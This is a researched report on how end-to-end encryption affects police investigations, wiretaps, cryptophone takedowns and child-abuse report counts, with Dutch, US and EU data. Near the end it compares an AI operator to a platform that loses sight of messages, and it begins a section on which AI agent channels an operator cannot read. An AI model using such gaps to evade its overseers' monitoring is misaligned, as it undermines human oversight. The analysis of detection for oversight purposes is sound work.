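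The police in one country might lose cases against people whose messages they never read and, at the same time, gain cases against the customers of a company they had hacked. An average over both groups could hide large effects in opposite directions.

### What the verdicts rule out

Klerman and Lee find that, under many plausible assumptions, selection is only partial and differences in win rates still carry some information. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose 1984 article began much of the research on which disputes reach trial, had thought the selection effect was so strong that win rates revealed nothing about the quality of the cases or the legal standard.

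The Dutch study provides information about the last factor of the equation. If the PGP and comparison groups are otherwise comparable, the 95% interval for the verdicts implies that at most about 2% of convictions are lost at the trial stage. That rules out the possibility that prosecutors routinely take cases to court without the messages they need and then lose them, as in the example where the rate fell to 76%. It also counts against the milder example, in which misleading files lowered the rate by four points.

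But the verdicts provide no upper limit on how many offences the police missed or how many cases prosecutors dropped. Even the 2% limit is uncertain, because the two groups involved such different crimes.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a record of dropped cases. Prosecutors' offices can already track much of this. The Safety and Justice Challenge, a US criminal justice initiative, suggests measuring how many cases prosecutors reject and how many they dismiss after filing, and notes that problems with evidence are one reason for dismissal. The CPS counts prosecutions that stop because the victim no longer supports them, and recorded 109 in rape-flagged cases in the first quarter of 2026. A similar entry for unreadable messages would show how often encryption contributed to a dropped case, especially if the case file also listed the other evidence.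 Hartel and van Wegberg suggest examining police files and interviewing detectives. These methods would not reveal crimes the police never detected.

Clearance rates measure the share of recorded crimes that the police count as solved, so they also cover cases that never reach court. Researchers could compare these rates before and after encryption becomes common, but they would need a comparison group because clearance rates change for many reasons. The Crime and Justice Policy Lab's *Crime Prevention Through Intelligence and Information Sharing* (2023) makes this kind of comparison for a different technology. Philadelphia gave 435 smartphones to officers in three police districts in 2021 and opened centres to analyse crime information. The researchers compared these districts with six others that had similar levels of serious crime but received no phones, and report that the clearance rate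 for violent crime rose from 24% to 30%.

WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for everyone in 2016, so researchers can't compare districts with and without it. They could instead compare crimes that depend heavily on messages with crimes that don't, much as the rape review looked separately at offences with less digital evidence.

Clearance rates also leave out crimes that the police never record. Victim surveys can help estimate how many there are. The Ministry of Justice cites a survey estimate of 128,000 rape victims a year, about three times the 43,187 adult rapes that police recorded in 2019–20. But a drug sale has no victim to report it in a survey, and drug crimes made up more than half of the Dutch PGP judgments.

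Evidence would be stronger if encryption reached different places at different times, because the places still without it could be used to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without it. The Cato Institute's *Prosecutorial Reform and Local Crime Rates* uses this design to study American prosecutors who took office on reform platforms at various dates between 2005 and 2023. It found that they typically reduced charges and convictions per capita, especially for minor offences. Convictions per capita fall when cases disappear before trial, even if the conviction rate stays steady.

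For encryption, such a study would need a service that turned it on country by country, or a phone company that did so model by model, on dates unrelated to local crime trends. Offenders could bias the comparison by moving to an encrypted app before encryption became the default in their area. Areas without default encryption would then already have lost some cases, so the study would underestimate the effect.

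## What encryption does to police investigations

Court judgments cannot show how many investigations encryption ends before trial. Jansen and colleagues asked the people who run investigations in the Netherlands, who might know. The Dutch justice minister requested the study after European governments declared in 2020 that they wanted both strong encryption and effective policing.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people, in 16 sessions, from the police, the prosecution service and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the state laboratory that handles devices the police cannot open. They then sent a questionnaire to police specialists, and 177 completed it, a response rate of 20%. They also interviewed three prosecutors and five judges and examining magistrates in depth, and read published judgments in which encryption came up. Specialists with strong views on encryption may have been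 more likely to respond, and many respondents worked in digital investigation. The percentages therefore describe specialists' opinions rather than the average detective's experience.

All the respondents or their teams had encountered encryption in the previous five years, and 89% said they were meeting it more often. Among those who investigated organised crime, 91% said encryption played a role in at least half of their cases, compared with 36% for common, less serious crime. The lower figure surprised the researchers, since suspects in minor cases carry encrypted phones too. These suspects may unlock their phones more willingly, but one respondent said that in minor cases the team doesn't submit encrypted devices for examination because it takes too much time. If that is common, encryption may do much of its damage in minor cases, which the Dutch court study barely covered.

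### Stopped cases and faster ones

Police stop an investigation when they have too little evidence and don't expect to decrypt the rest. One prosecutor recalled several investigations into violence, contract killings and drugs that ended this way. The suspects used phones from Ennetcom, a company that sold encrypted handsets, and tapping them produced nothing. Another interviewee was certain that suspects had gone free because police could not get into their data, but a third had never seen an investigation abandoned purely because the encryption was too hard to break.

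These accounts are compatible, because encryption is rarely the only consideration. The survey asked specialists to choose up to three criteria that matter most in deciding whether to continue a case involving encryption. The two most common choices were the priority of the case (86%) and the chance of getting at the data (55%).

Two other survey questions come closer to measuring the loss: how often the police get access to encrypted communications in an investigation, and how often a team can complete an investigation successfully when it can't open a potential piece of evidence.

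| Respondent's estimate | Police get access to encrypted communications | Team succeeds without access |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% of cases | 22.6% | 13.0% |
| 25–50% of cases | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 50–75% of cases | 34.5% | 37.3% |
| 75–100% of cases | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| Don't know or not applicable | 4.5% | 6.8% |

Taking the midpoint of each range, the average respondent thought that police get access about 45% of the time and that teams succeed about half the time without it. By these estimates, police fail to get access and the investigation then fails in about a quarter of cases. The share that fails because of encryption is smaller, since some of those investigations would have failed anyway, and the unopened device may have held nothing useful. One prosecutor said that when police get into three of a suspect's four devices, they can't know what was on the fourth. The estimates are also guesses,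 and those given in interviews for how often police get at relevant encrypted information ranged from a few per cent to 75%.

Once police have the messages, an investigation can go much faster. One interviewee said that cases that used to take three months to a year now take four or five weeks. Interviewees confirmed that offenders who trust their phones write more openly. In one drug case, taps and surveillance took a lot of time and yielded nothing, but decrypted messages then showed that the suspect was directing several drug laboratories.

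This helps explain why the specialists disagreed about encryption. About 42% judged its role in investigations to be negative, 38% positive and 20% neither, and many of the comments distinguished between the time before decryption and the time after it. Encryption doesn't deserve credit for everything that decrypted messages reveal, since the police could have tapped the same offenders on an ordinary phone line. It helped the police only because offenders were franker than they would otherwise have been, and because many of them gathered on a few services.

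Jansen and colleagues concluded that they couldn't establish how many cases go unsolved because of encryption, how many additional cases the police solve because of it, or how much time it adds or saves overall. An investigation depends on too many other circumstances, including luck.

### Encryption by default and encryption by choice

Several interviewees distinguished between encryption built into products that nearly everyone uses, such as WhatsApp or a phone with a fingerprint lock, and encryption that a suspect deliberately chooses in order to hide something. Deliberate use includes buying a "cryptophone" from a company like Ennetcom or storing files in a container made with the program VeraCrypt. One interviewee estimated that deliberate encryption plays a role in about 5% of cases.

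The interviewees generally said that police have a good chance of getting past default encryption but a worse chance of getting past encryption the suspect has chosen. One officer said that his department could always get into phones with a standard lock. A prosecutor disagreed about the newest models, on which manufacturers limit passcode attempts or build in delays. The study has no figures that could resolve the disagreement.

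Police cannot read WhatsApp messages through a wiretap any more than they can read messages from a cryptophone, so whether suspects chose encryption deliberately makes little difference to interception. It matters at the endpoint, because people who never thought about encryption are more likely to write down a password, hand over an unlocked phone, or let their messages be backed up to a poorly protected cloud account. One interviewee had seen this happen when suspects bought new phones and forgot to change the settings.

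Deliberate encryption also attracts police attention. One interviewee said that if police seized seventy normal phones and two encrypted ones, they would concentrate on the two. Some interviewees said that offenders increasingly choose default encryption, such as WhatsApp's, because it is less conspicuous. The researchers warn against treating even a cryptophone as proof of crime. The phones are legal, and journalists and companies with trade secrets have good reasons to protect their communications.

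"From code to courtroom", a chapter in *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing*, counts the published Dutch judgments that mention each kind of encryption. The number mentioning WhatsApp rose from 374 in 2016 to 1,953 in 2023, and the number mentioning EncroChat, a cryptophone service that police infiltrated, rose from zero to 214. These are only rough signs of a trend, because the published judgments are a small and changing selection and a mention of WhatsApp doesn't mean that encryption hindered the police.

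### What American wiretap counts can show

The United States publishes the number of wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, a figure the Dutch researchers lacked. Judges and prosecutors must report on wiretaps to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which sends Congress an annual report.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2015* (2016) gives the figures for 2015. The U.S. Courts' *2023 Wiretap Report* (2024) and *2024 Wiretap Report* (2025) give those for the next two rows, and the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2025* gives those for the last row. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

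| Year | All authorised wiretaps | State: encrypted | State: not decrypted | Federal: encrypted | Federal: not decrypted | Not decrypted, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 238 | 218 | 234 | 207 | 20% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 258 | 220 | 350 | 313 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 229 | 217 | 296 | 269 | 28% |

By 2025, more than a quarter of all wiretaps included messages that investigators couldn't decrypt. In 2015, investigators encountered encryption in only 13 wiretaps and couldn't decrypt 11 of them. The number of state wiretaps with encryption rose to 57 in 2016, according to the U.S. Courts. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* cited the 2015 figures as evidence against the FBI's warnings, an argument that would not work today.

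But these figures don't measure how many cases were lost, because they leave out investigators who didn't apply for a wiretap because they expected it to be useless. The Justice Department told the Senate in early 2016 that the count covers only the "extremely rare instances" in which agents unexpectedly encounter encryption after obtaining an order, in answers quoted by emptywheel's *FBI Still Not Counting How Often Encryption Hinders Their Investigations*. The department wanted Congress to worry about encryption, so this explanation suited it, but Motherboard's *Data Shows Little Evidence for FBI's Concerns About Criminals Going Dark* notes that outside experts also reported that investigators skip such applications. Doing so makes economic sense, since a wiretap cost an average of $92,963 in 2025.

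If encryption discourages wiretap applications, the number of wiretaps should fall as encryption spreads. The number fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, and almost all of the decline was in wiretaps for which drugs were the most serious offence, which fell from 3,292 to 887. That is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The Drug Enforcement Administration cleared a backlog of old wiretap cases in 2024, which inflated that year's total and made the fall in 2025 look steeper. The investigations office of the Department of Homeland Security attributed its decline to government shutdowns, changed priorities and staff losses. Many applications in 2025 also cited drugs together with other offences, so the drug figures for 2015 and 2025 may not be comparable.

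The count can also exaggerate the problem, because a suspect who sends encrypted messages may still discuss a delivery in an ordinary phone call, which the same wiretap records. The annual reports do not define when a wiretap has "encountered" encryption. Almost every smartphone sends some encrypted traffic, so a literal reading would include most wiretaps on mobile phones. Only 30% of wiretaps in 2025 were counted as encountering encryption, which suggests that officials use a narrower definition, and perhaps not all the same one.

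Many prosecutors' reports are also missing. In 2025, the office had no matching data from prosecutors for 329 of the wiretaps that judges reported, about a fifth of the total. In 2015, it had none for 1,369, or a third. Some prosecutors delay their reports to protect an ongoing investigation, and the office leaves out reports that fail its data quality checks. If the 329 wiretaps also lack information about encryption, excluding them raises the share in which investigators failed to decrypt messages from 28% to about 35%.

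The count of wiretaps itself may have a much larger gap. Gidari (2016), in *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up*, found that the courts had reported 3,554 wiretaps for 2014, while the four major carriers said they had carried out 10,712. Gidari, a lawyer who had long worked on surveillance, found none of the proposed explanations convincing. The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021) reports that lawyers, judges and lawmakers had been criticising the undercount for at least 15 years.

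Convictions can't fill these gaps, because they often come years after the wiretap. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 503 convictions by the end of that year. Prosecutors also reported 1,217 convictions from wiretaps that ended earlier, more than half of them from before 2024. Comparing one year's encrypted wiretaps with that year's convictions would therefore mean little. Researchers would have to follow individual wiretaps for several years and compare encrypted and unencrypted ones in similar cases.

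The FBI struggled to count the phones it could not unlock. In 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data" (The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015). In 2017 officials began telling Congress and the public that encryption had kept the FBI out of thousands of phones, including nearly 7,800 in a single year. The bureau later admitted that programming errors had inflated the figure (Pfefferkorn, *Why Jimmy Can’t Count*, 2018). The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000 (MacRumors, *FBI 'Grossly Inflated' Statistics on Investigations Stymied by Encrypted Smartphones*, 2018).

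### Working around a channel

When investigators can't read a message in transit, they look for the same information elsewhere. In the Dutch survey, specialists reported how often they use various methods to obtain encrypted data or work without it. The table shows the share who answered "often" or "always".

| Method | Often or always |
|---|---|
| Passing the job to another police department or an outside body | 61.6% |
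| Trying passwords or keys by computer | 58.7% |
| Other investigative means, such as interviews, surveillance and house searches | 54.2% |
| Getting around the encryption, for example by finding the key | 50.1% |
| Arresting suspects while their devices are unlocked | 41.8% |
| Cooperation from the suspect | 27.2% |
| Hacking a device under the special police power | 2.3% |
| Ordering someone other than the suspect to decrypt | 1.1% |

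Location and contact records are especially useful for identifying people. An interviewee gave the example of a phone that connects to the same mast every midnight, which suggests where its owner sleeps. If the phone also passes a particular mast on the A4 motorway every week, police can further narrow down who the owner might be. These records can place two people in a car without showing what they talked about, so they are better evidence of who was involved than of what anyone intended.

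They also depend on companies that may be hard to reach. Requests to foreign providers often take at least six months and sometimes two years, and the American authorities demand strong grounds for suspicion. Interviewees expected more metadata to become encrypted and feared that 5G networks would make phones harder to locate. One interviewee guessed that police identify and locate fewer than 5% of offenders who use several layers of concealment online.

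A seized phone can contain the whole conversation, but police often need to unlock it first. A computer can try one passcode after another, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute typically spends up to three months on this before reporting back to the police. It receives more requests than it can handle. Officers improve the odds by searching the house for notes and finding out the names of pets, which people often use in passwords. Dutch police may not force a suspect to reveal a password, because people have a right not to incriminate themselves. But they may press a suspect's finger to the phone if the force is proportionate, and Dutch courts have accepted this.

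The surest way to avoid a locked device is to arrest the suspect while they are using it. Police can time the arrest by watching the suspect's internet connection to see when they are online, even if the traffic itself is unreadable. They may also check in advance whether the screen locks after a few minutes. One interviewee said that this approach succeeds in 80% of cases when police prepare extensively. The arrest can require surveillance, technicians and sometimes a special arrest team, and police have arrested one suspect in a full lecture hall. Officers find out what the suspect was doing only after the arrest, when they have fewer opportunities to check it against other sources.

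Some messages survive in a backup. In one Dutch case, prosecutors wanted to get a new SIM card for a victim's number, use it to reset the password of a Google account, and search the account for copies of WhatsApp messages. A judge refused, partly because the plan resembled hacking, which the law allows only against suspects. In a later case, where the victim had died, another judge allowed the method for up to eleven days of messages.

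Police can also hack the suspect's device remotely. In the 2021 and 2022 interviews, a prosecutor said Dutch police had done this 28 times, compared with thousands of cases involving encryption. Only one specialised police team may carry out the hack, and the police must buy expensive single-use software licences. One examining magistrate said that, apart from PGP phones, hacking had mostly provided leads rather than direct evidence.

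Police can also get information through the people in a conversation. With a magistrate's permission, they have sometimes been able to read along in a WhatsApp group. Informants and undercover officers can report what offenders tell them, but not what the offenders write to others. An undercover FBI agent learned from the head of Phantom Secure, a Canadian company with about 20,000 customers, that the company had developed its phones for drug trafficking.

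Suspects are a less dependable source of passwords. An interviewee who worked on child abuse cases said that 80 to 90% of suspects talk freely about what they did, but only about 5% give up a password. Another officer, however, had obtained passwords from three of the four suspects in his cases who had deliberately encrypted their data. One suspect gave police a password that made the drive look empty, and they could not prove that it was a decoy.

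### Capturing a whole service

All these methods target one suspect or a small group at a time. When many criminals use the same specialised service, police can instead target the company that runs it. Dutch police and their foreign partners did this with several cryptophone providers, including Ennetcom in 2016, EncroChat in 2020 and Sky ECC in 2021. Users could quickly erase everything on their phones, but each company's messages or keys passed through servers that police could seize or infiltrate.

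The Ennetcom server alone provided 3.5 million data points from 19,000 people. The Dutch police unit that handles such data told Jansen and colleagues that decrypted messages had been used in 1,200 to 1,300 criminal investigations, with more being added every week or month. By the end of 2023, 541 published Dutch judgments mentioned EncroChat and 355 mentioned Sky ECC. One prosecutor estimated that decrypted messages made up about 70% of the evidence in many organised crime files. An officer said that detectives had struggled to find useful evidence before these operations and now had an abundance of it.

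In other operations, police let the service keep running. The FBI secretly ran its own messaging platform, ANOM, and Europol announced 800 arrests when the operation became public. Dutch police read messages on another service, Exclu, for five months before arresting 42 people in early 2023.

These totals show what police gained from the operations, not the net effect of encryption. Some of the suspects would have faced prosecution anyway, and the count of investigations doesn't show how many ended in a conviction. The totals also leave out the years when police could read nothing. After the first EncroChat phone was discovered, the forensic institute needed two to three years before it could decrypt one, and offenders used the service freely during that time. Police could then follow live conversations for at most two months.

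Police may not be able to keep breaking into criminals' encrypted messages. Interviewees said that offenders now distrust cryptophones and spread their conversations over several services. One person may write on one app and the other reply on another, so police who break into only one get half the exchange. Andy Kaag, a former head of the Dutch police investigation unit, was more optimistic, arguing that criminals who operate worldwide will always have to communicate. But the messages are of little use without people to read them, and several specialists complained that the police, prosecutors and courts lacked the staff to handle the evidence they already had.

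### Fair trials and bulk evidence

Defence lawyers' broadest objection to these operations was that the authorities might have collected the messages unlawfully, since they had captured the communications of thousands of people at once, many of whom were not suspects at the time. More than a hundred Dutch defence lawyers complained in a public appeal in 2022 that the prosecution service was not open about its methods. Lawyers in different countries shared documents and arguments.

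In 2023, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that Dutch judges must presume that operations by foreign authorities, such as the EncroChat hack, were lawful, because states that cooperate in criminal matters trust one another's legal systems. Judges need to examine the reliability of the results only if something specific casts doubt on it. The ruling settled these points in many Dutch cases, but it also means a Dutch defendant can't ask a Dutch court to review the foreign hack in full. *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing* raises the possibility of "jurisdiction shopping", in which the parties choose the country whose rules suit them best.

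A narrower objection concerns the defence's access to the data. In a case known as Tandem, prosecutors searched the Ennetcom data three times, using terms such as names and email addresses, to obtain a smaller set that they could explore freely, and then selected messages from it as evidence. The legal scholar Galič argued that the defence should be able to search both this set and the complete data, because the prosecutors' selection might omit material that clears a defendant. Egberts, a Dutch prosecutor, replied that most of the complete data concerned strangers, and that the investigators in a later Tandem case had not had full access to it either.

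The European Court of Human Rights takes a position between these two. It regards a poorly justified request for the complete data as a "fishing expedition", but says the defence should generally have access to the smaller set. In the later Tandem case, defence lawyers could visit the forensic institute twice and use its search engine, Hansken. Since 2023, lawyers have been able to search the data relevant to their case remotely, and the system does not record their search terms. The courts have not required the two sides to have identical software.

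Decrypted messages can also be less reliable than they look. Several interviewees considered them more trustworthy than witnesses because outsiders would have struggled to alter them. But the data may include only one side of a conversation, and someone still has to work out who used each username and what the slang meant. In one case involving Ennetcom data, a court excluded evidence because the authorities had captured confidential communications between lawyers and clients.

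These disputes slowed many cases, and some prosecutors and defendants responded by making deals. In one kind of agreement, the defendant confesses in return for a shorter sentence and often gives up the right to appeal. One prosecutor agreed to a deal after the defence submitted a 125-page request for further investigation. One court rejected a deal and imposed a much heavier sentence than the prosecution had asked for. The legal scholar Peters found that agreed sentences are usually close to what defendants would have received after years of litigation.

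## What happened when platforms stopped scanning messages

The police methods in the Dutch survey mostly start with a suspect. A detective who can't read a wiretap still knows whose phone to seize. Many investigations into child abuse images begin before there is a suspect, when a company scans the messages on its own service and finds an illegal picture that nobody has reported. If the company turns on end-to-end encryption, it can no longer do this, and the police may never learn about the crime.

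Much like that company, an AI operator runs the system, would often be the first to notice harm, and loses sight of everyone's messages at once when a channel becomes unreadable. This loss affects detection, the first stage of the case funnel, and court judgments contain almost no information about that stage. Companies also count what they report, so there are figures from before and after the loss.

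### How platforms find and report abuse images

Companies mostly search for abuse images that someone has already identified. Software turns each file into a hash, a short string that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different cryptographic hash, but perceptual hashes, such as those made by PhotoDNA, stay similar when someone resizes a picture. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that Congress designated as the national clearing house for such cases, maintains a shared list of hashes. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding it. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to more than 12.1 million hashes.

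Hash matching can't find new images, so some companies use classifiers, machine-learning programs that estimate whether an image shows abuse or a conversation looks like grooming. Classifiers seem to make more mistakes. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives an error rate of 0.54% for Google's hash matching in 2024, compared with 13% for the tools that the social app Yubo uses to detect new images and grooming. Both methods need readable content, which the server of an end-to-end encrypted service doesn't have.

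US law requires companies to report abuse images to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of them, but it doesn't require them to look for them. NCMEC passes the reports to police around the world, and 77% of those it received in 2025 involved users outside the United States. It labels a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on. It labels other reports "informational", because they either lack that information or concern a viral picture that many people have already reported.

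The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of all reports, so a single company's decision can noticeably change the total.

### Messenger after December 2023

Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of this fall came from a change in counting, because from March 2024 Meta "bundled" reports about the same viral picture or video. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, told Congress on NCMEC's behalf that the 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents. By these figures, bundling explains 8.7 million of the 15.7 million fewer reports, and the other 7 million are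 a real fall.

Souras named three likely causes of the decline. Meta had stopped reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but not the law, which explained at most 200,000 of the drop. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss had each sent at least 20% fewer reports, and NCMEC didn't know why. Souras considered Messenger's encryption the most probable cause. After NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for the images Meta no longer reported, Facebook's total was still about 6.9 million lower than in 2023.

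That is almost the whole net fall of 7 million, so increases elsewhere must have roughly cancelled out the losses at the other five companies. In 2023, Meta employees warned in internal messages that encryption could eliminate 7.5 million Messenger reports a year, according to IBTimes UK (2026). The messages were disclosed in a lawsuit brought by New Mexico. The warning is good evidence because employees made it before the event and so could not have fitted it to the outcome.

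The match is closer than expected, though. Some chats remained readable until the summer, so the fall in 2024 should have been well below a full year's loss. Perhaps Meta moved most users to encryption early, or the forecast was too low, or something besides encryption reduced Facebook's reports.

Meta (2026) gave a different explanation in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, writing that grouping viral content "contributed significantly" to the drop in reports. That is true of the fall from 36.2 million to 20.5 million, but it doesn't explain the 7 million, which NCMEC calculated after undoing the grouping.

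The falls at other companies are a reason for caution, because they show that reports can drop sharply for reasons that even NCMEC can't identify. The cause may simply be that a company scanned fewer files. Microsoft told the European Commission that it had found about 32,000 abuse files worldwide in 2023 and 26,000 in 2024, but the number of files it scanned also fell, from 11.7 billion to 9.6 billion, and the proportion it identified as abuse didn't change.

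The change also varied by country. Referrals about abuse images fell by 24% between the first and second halves of 2024, according to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, but they rose in 88 countries and territories and fell in 91. They rose by 72% in Ukraine, for example, and fell by 54% in the Philippines. Encryption would affect countries unequally, because Messenger is more popular in some than in others. Bundling also complicates the comparison, because it began partway through the first half of the year. A better test would be whether referrals fell most where Messenger was most popular.

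### Europe's two gaps

European data are a cleaner test, because many companies there appear to have stopped scanning without any change in encryption. On 21 December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, with no exception for voluntary scanning. NCMEC (2022) found that reports concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks and by 58% over the first 18 weeks. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo had publicly promised to continue scanning, but Facebook was not among them.

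Over the whole of 2021, reports concerning the EU fell from 1.05 million to 0.56 million, while those concerning the rest of the world rose by 39%. If EU reports had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1.46 million. The actual total was about 62% lower.

A temporary exemption allowed companies to scan again from 2 August 2021, but NCMEC's *Briefly* note on voluntary detection reports that the numbers stayed low for the rest of that year. They had recovered by 2022. The table combines NCMEC's counts for 2020 and 2021 with those the European Commission published for the following years.

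| Year | Files in reports concerning the EU | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.27 million | Scanning permitted until 21 December |
| 2021 | 1.78 million | No exemption until 2 August |
| 2022 | 5.24 million | Exemption in force all year |
| 2023 | 3.44 million | Messenger encryption begins in December |
| 2024 | 2.65 million | Messenger encryption completed in summer |

The number of reported files fell sharply when the rules barred scanning and recovered after the exemption allowed it again. Changes in crime are very unlikely to explain that pattern.

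The later rows are weaker evidence against encryption. The number of files fell by 34% in 2023, when Messenger's encryption had barely begun, and by only 23% in 2024. Meta's own count of abuse files from EU users fell much more steeply in 2024, from 3.6 million to 1.5 million. The two counts must cover different things, because Meta's figure for 2023 is higher than NCMEC's total for all companies. The Commission warns that data from different providers may not be comparable.

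The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, had warned of a "drastic decline" in tips, but the number dipped only slightly. Meister (2026) reports in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* ("Still masses of tips about child abuse") that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 a month in June. The BKA said that the number often fluctuates and that it had found no concrete link between the dip and the lapse.

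This is probably because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning, citing other legal grounds. Companies lost their explicit permission to scan in both 2020 and 2026, but reports collapsed only in 2020. Detection seems to depend on whether the largest companies actually scan. The evidence for 2026 comes from one country and covers less than three months, and Meister opposes the scanning law. But the figures came from the German government and the BKA, and they contradicted the BKA's own warning.

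The EU restored the exemption on 23 July 2026, and it runs until April 2028, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. It no longer covers encrypted messaging (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026).

### What a missing report is worth

The seven million missing incidents can't be counted as seven million missing cases. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that many people in child protection are exasperated when others treat 36 million reports as 36 million victims. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) distinguishes illegal incidents from those that are detected, those that are reported and those that are "uniquely actionable". These categories amount to a case funnel for platform reports.

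Many reports contain material that NCMEC has already seen. Companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Hash matching finds known pictures, so the reports lost to encryption probably included many duplicates. But a known picture can still lead police to a suspect they hadn't heard of, the person who sent it.

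Other reports contain too little information for police to use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million reports in 2025, mostly about files in AI training data. Police couldn't act on any of them because they didn't identify a suspect or a location. Only 4% of Grindr's 111,000 reports gave any location. Without Amazon's reports, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would have been about 20.2 million, slightly lower than in 2024 instead of higher. NCMEC has since told the committee that all eight companies have significantly improved their reporting.

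Police and NCMEC also disagree about how many reports concern a crime. According to the BKA, only slightly more than half of the reports it receives from NCMEC are criminally relevant. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police put the share at just under 10%. In response, NCMEC examined the images and videos in every report it had sent to Switzerland in 2020 and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material. NCMEC says it used a very conservative definition and that the Swiss police didn't reply to its questions.

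The number of reports can also rise without any increase in crime. Since May 2024, US law has required companies to report online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. These reports rose from 186,000 in 2023 to 546,000 in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2025. Meta also expanded its scanning of Instagram in 2025. It could do so because Instagram encrypted chats end to end only for users who chose it, as MLex reported from the New Mexico trial. The increase therefore doesn't show that enticement became seven times as common, or that Messenger's encryption did no harm.

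NCMEC (2025) says the 2024 fall occurred because detection and reporting weakened, not "because the crimes have stopped". The European evidence makes that plausible, but nobody has traced whether the missing reports led to fewer arrests. If half of the 7 million incidents were criminally relevant, as in Germany, that would still be 3.5 million. However, one offender may account for hundreds of incidents, and Meta notes that police in many countries receive more reports than they can handle. There, losing some reports might let officers spend more time on the others. The share of detected offences leading to a charge might then rise, even though a smaller share of all offences would be detected.

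### The dispute over encrypted messaging

NCMEC says encryption is important for privacy and doesn't ask companies to give it up, but its *Briefly* note on end-to-end encryption argues that they shouldn't adopt it without some other way to prevent, detect and report abuse. In principle, an app could check a picture on the user's phone against the list of hashes before encrypting it. The note quotes an abuse survivor who expects encryption to lead to fewer reports but not "fewer victims".

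In an article in the NZ Herald, Alex Murray of Britain's National Crime Agency made both of the European Police Chiefs' complaints, about detection and lawful access, against Facebook. Murray also contrasted Facebook's decline with increases at other top social media firms, although the article reports falls at X, Google, Discord and Microsoft.

Defenders of encryption worry that governments could turn a tool for finding abuse images against dissidents or journalists, since whoever controls the list of hashes decides what the software looks for. Opponents of scanning also question its accuracy and point to innocent people who have been accused because of it. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament, objected that almost half of the reports reaching the BKA were false alarms that intruded on private lives, including those of minors.

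Knowing how many children scanning has protected would help in weighing its benefits against these objections. The European Commission asks EU governments for the number of victims identified and offenders convicted, but some governments supplied only partial data and others supplied none in time for the Commission's report.

### What a platform can detect without reading messages

Encrypted services still produce reports. NCMEC lists WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram as the three platforms that submitted the most reports in 2024. A likely reason is that the people in a WhatsApp chat can read its messages, so if one of them reports a message, the app can send the company a readable copy. Meta says it now includes more of the conversation in its WhatsApp reports.

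This depends on someone complaining, and two people who trade abuse images have no reason to. Complaints may also come late. *Testimony of Michelle DeLaune* (DeLaune, 2025) discusses violent online groups that coerce children into hurting themselves. NCMEC received more than 1,300 reports about such groups in 2024, 69% of them from the public and 31% from platforms. Most came from parents or carers, who had noticed abuse that the platforms had missed, but typically only after learning that the child had self-harmed or attempted suicide. In 2025, the number of reports rose above 3,000, largely because companies reported more.

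Platforms can also look for suspicious behaviour. Meta uses machine learning to analyse dozens of combinations of metadata and public signals, such as a teenager blocking an adult or someone repeatedly searching for certain terms. In 2025, it flagged more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts this way. By comparison, it removed about 135,000 Instagram accounts in early 2025 for leaving sexualised comments or requesting sexual images. Meta doesn't say how many of the flagged accounts belonged to people who had done anything wrong, but it is very unlikely to be most of them. It therefore starts by making it harder for flagged accounts to find or contact teenagers, and disables those that show several signals.

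Companies share some signals about predatory accounts through a programme called Lantern. According to Meta, a founding member, Lantern contributed to action against 164,575 accounts between 2023 and 2025.

Evidence from a user's behaviour may be enough to restrict an account but not to support a police investigation. Meta estimates users' ages from their profiles, activity and contacts, and reports suspected exploitation even when the apparent victim claims to be an adult. Police told Meta that these reports didn't explain why it believed the person was a minor, so they couldn't get a judge's permission to request more records. Meta then added an explanation of its method and began to include at least 30 messages from the conversation, in case the person had revealed their age. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, Meta would have those messages only if a participant reported them.

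## Which AI channels an operator cannot read

When Meta encrypted Messenger, it could no longer read anyone's messages on that one channel. An AI agent may use several channels in a single task, and different companies can read different parts of the traffic.

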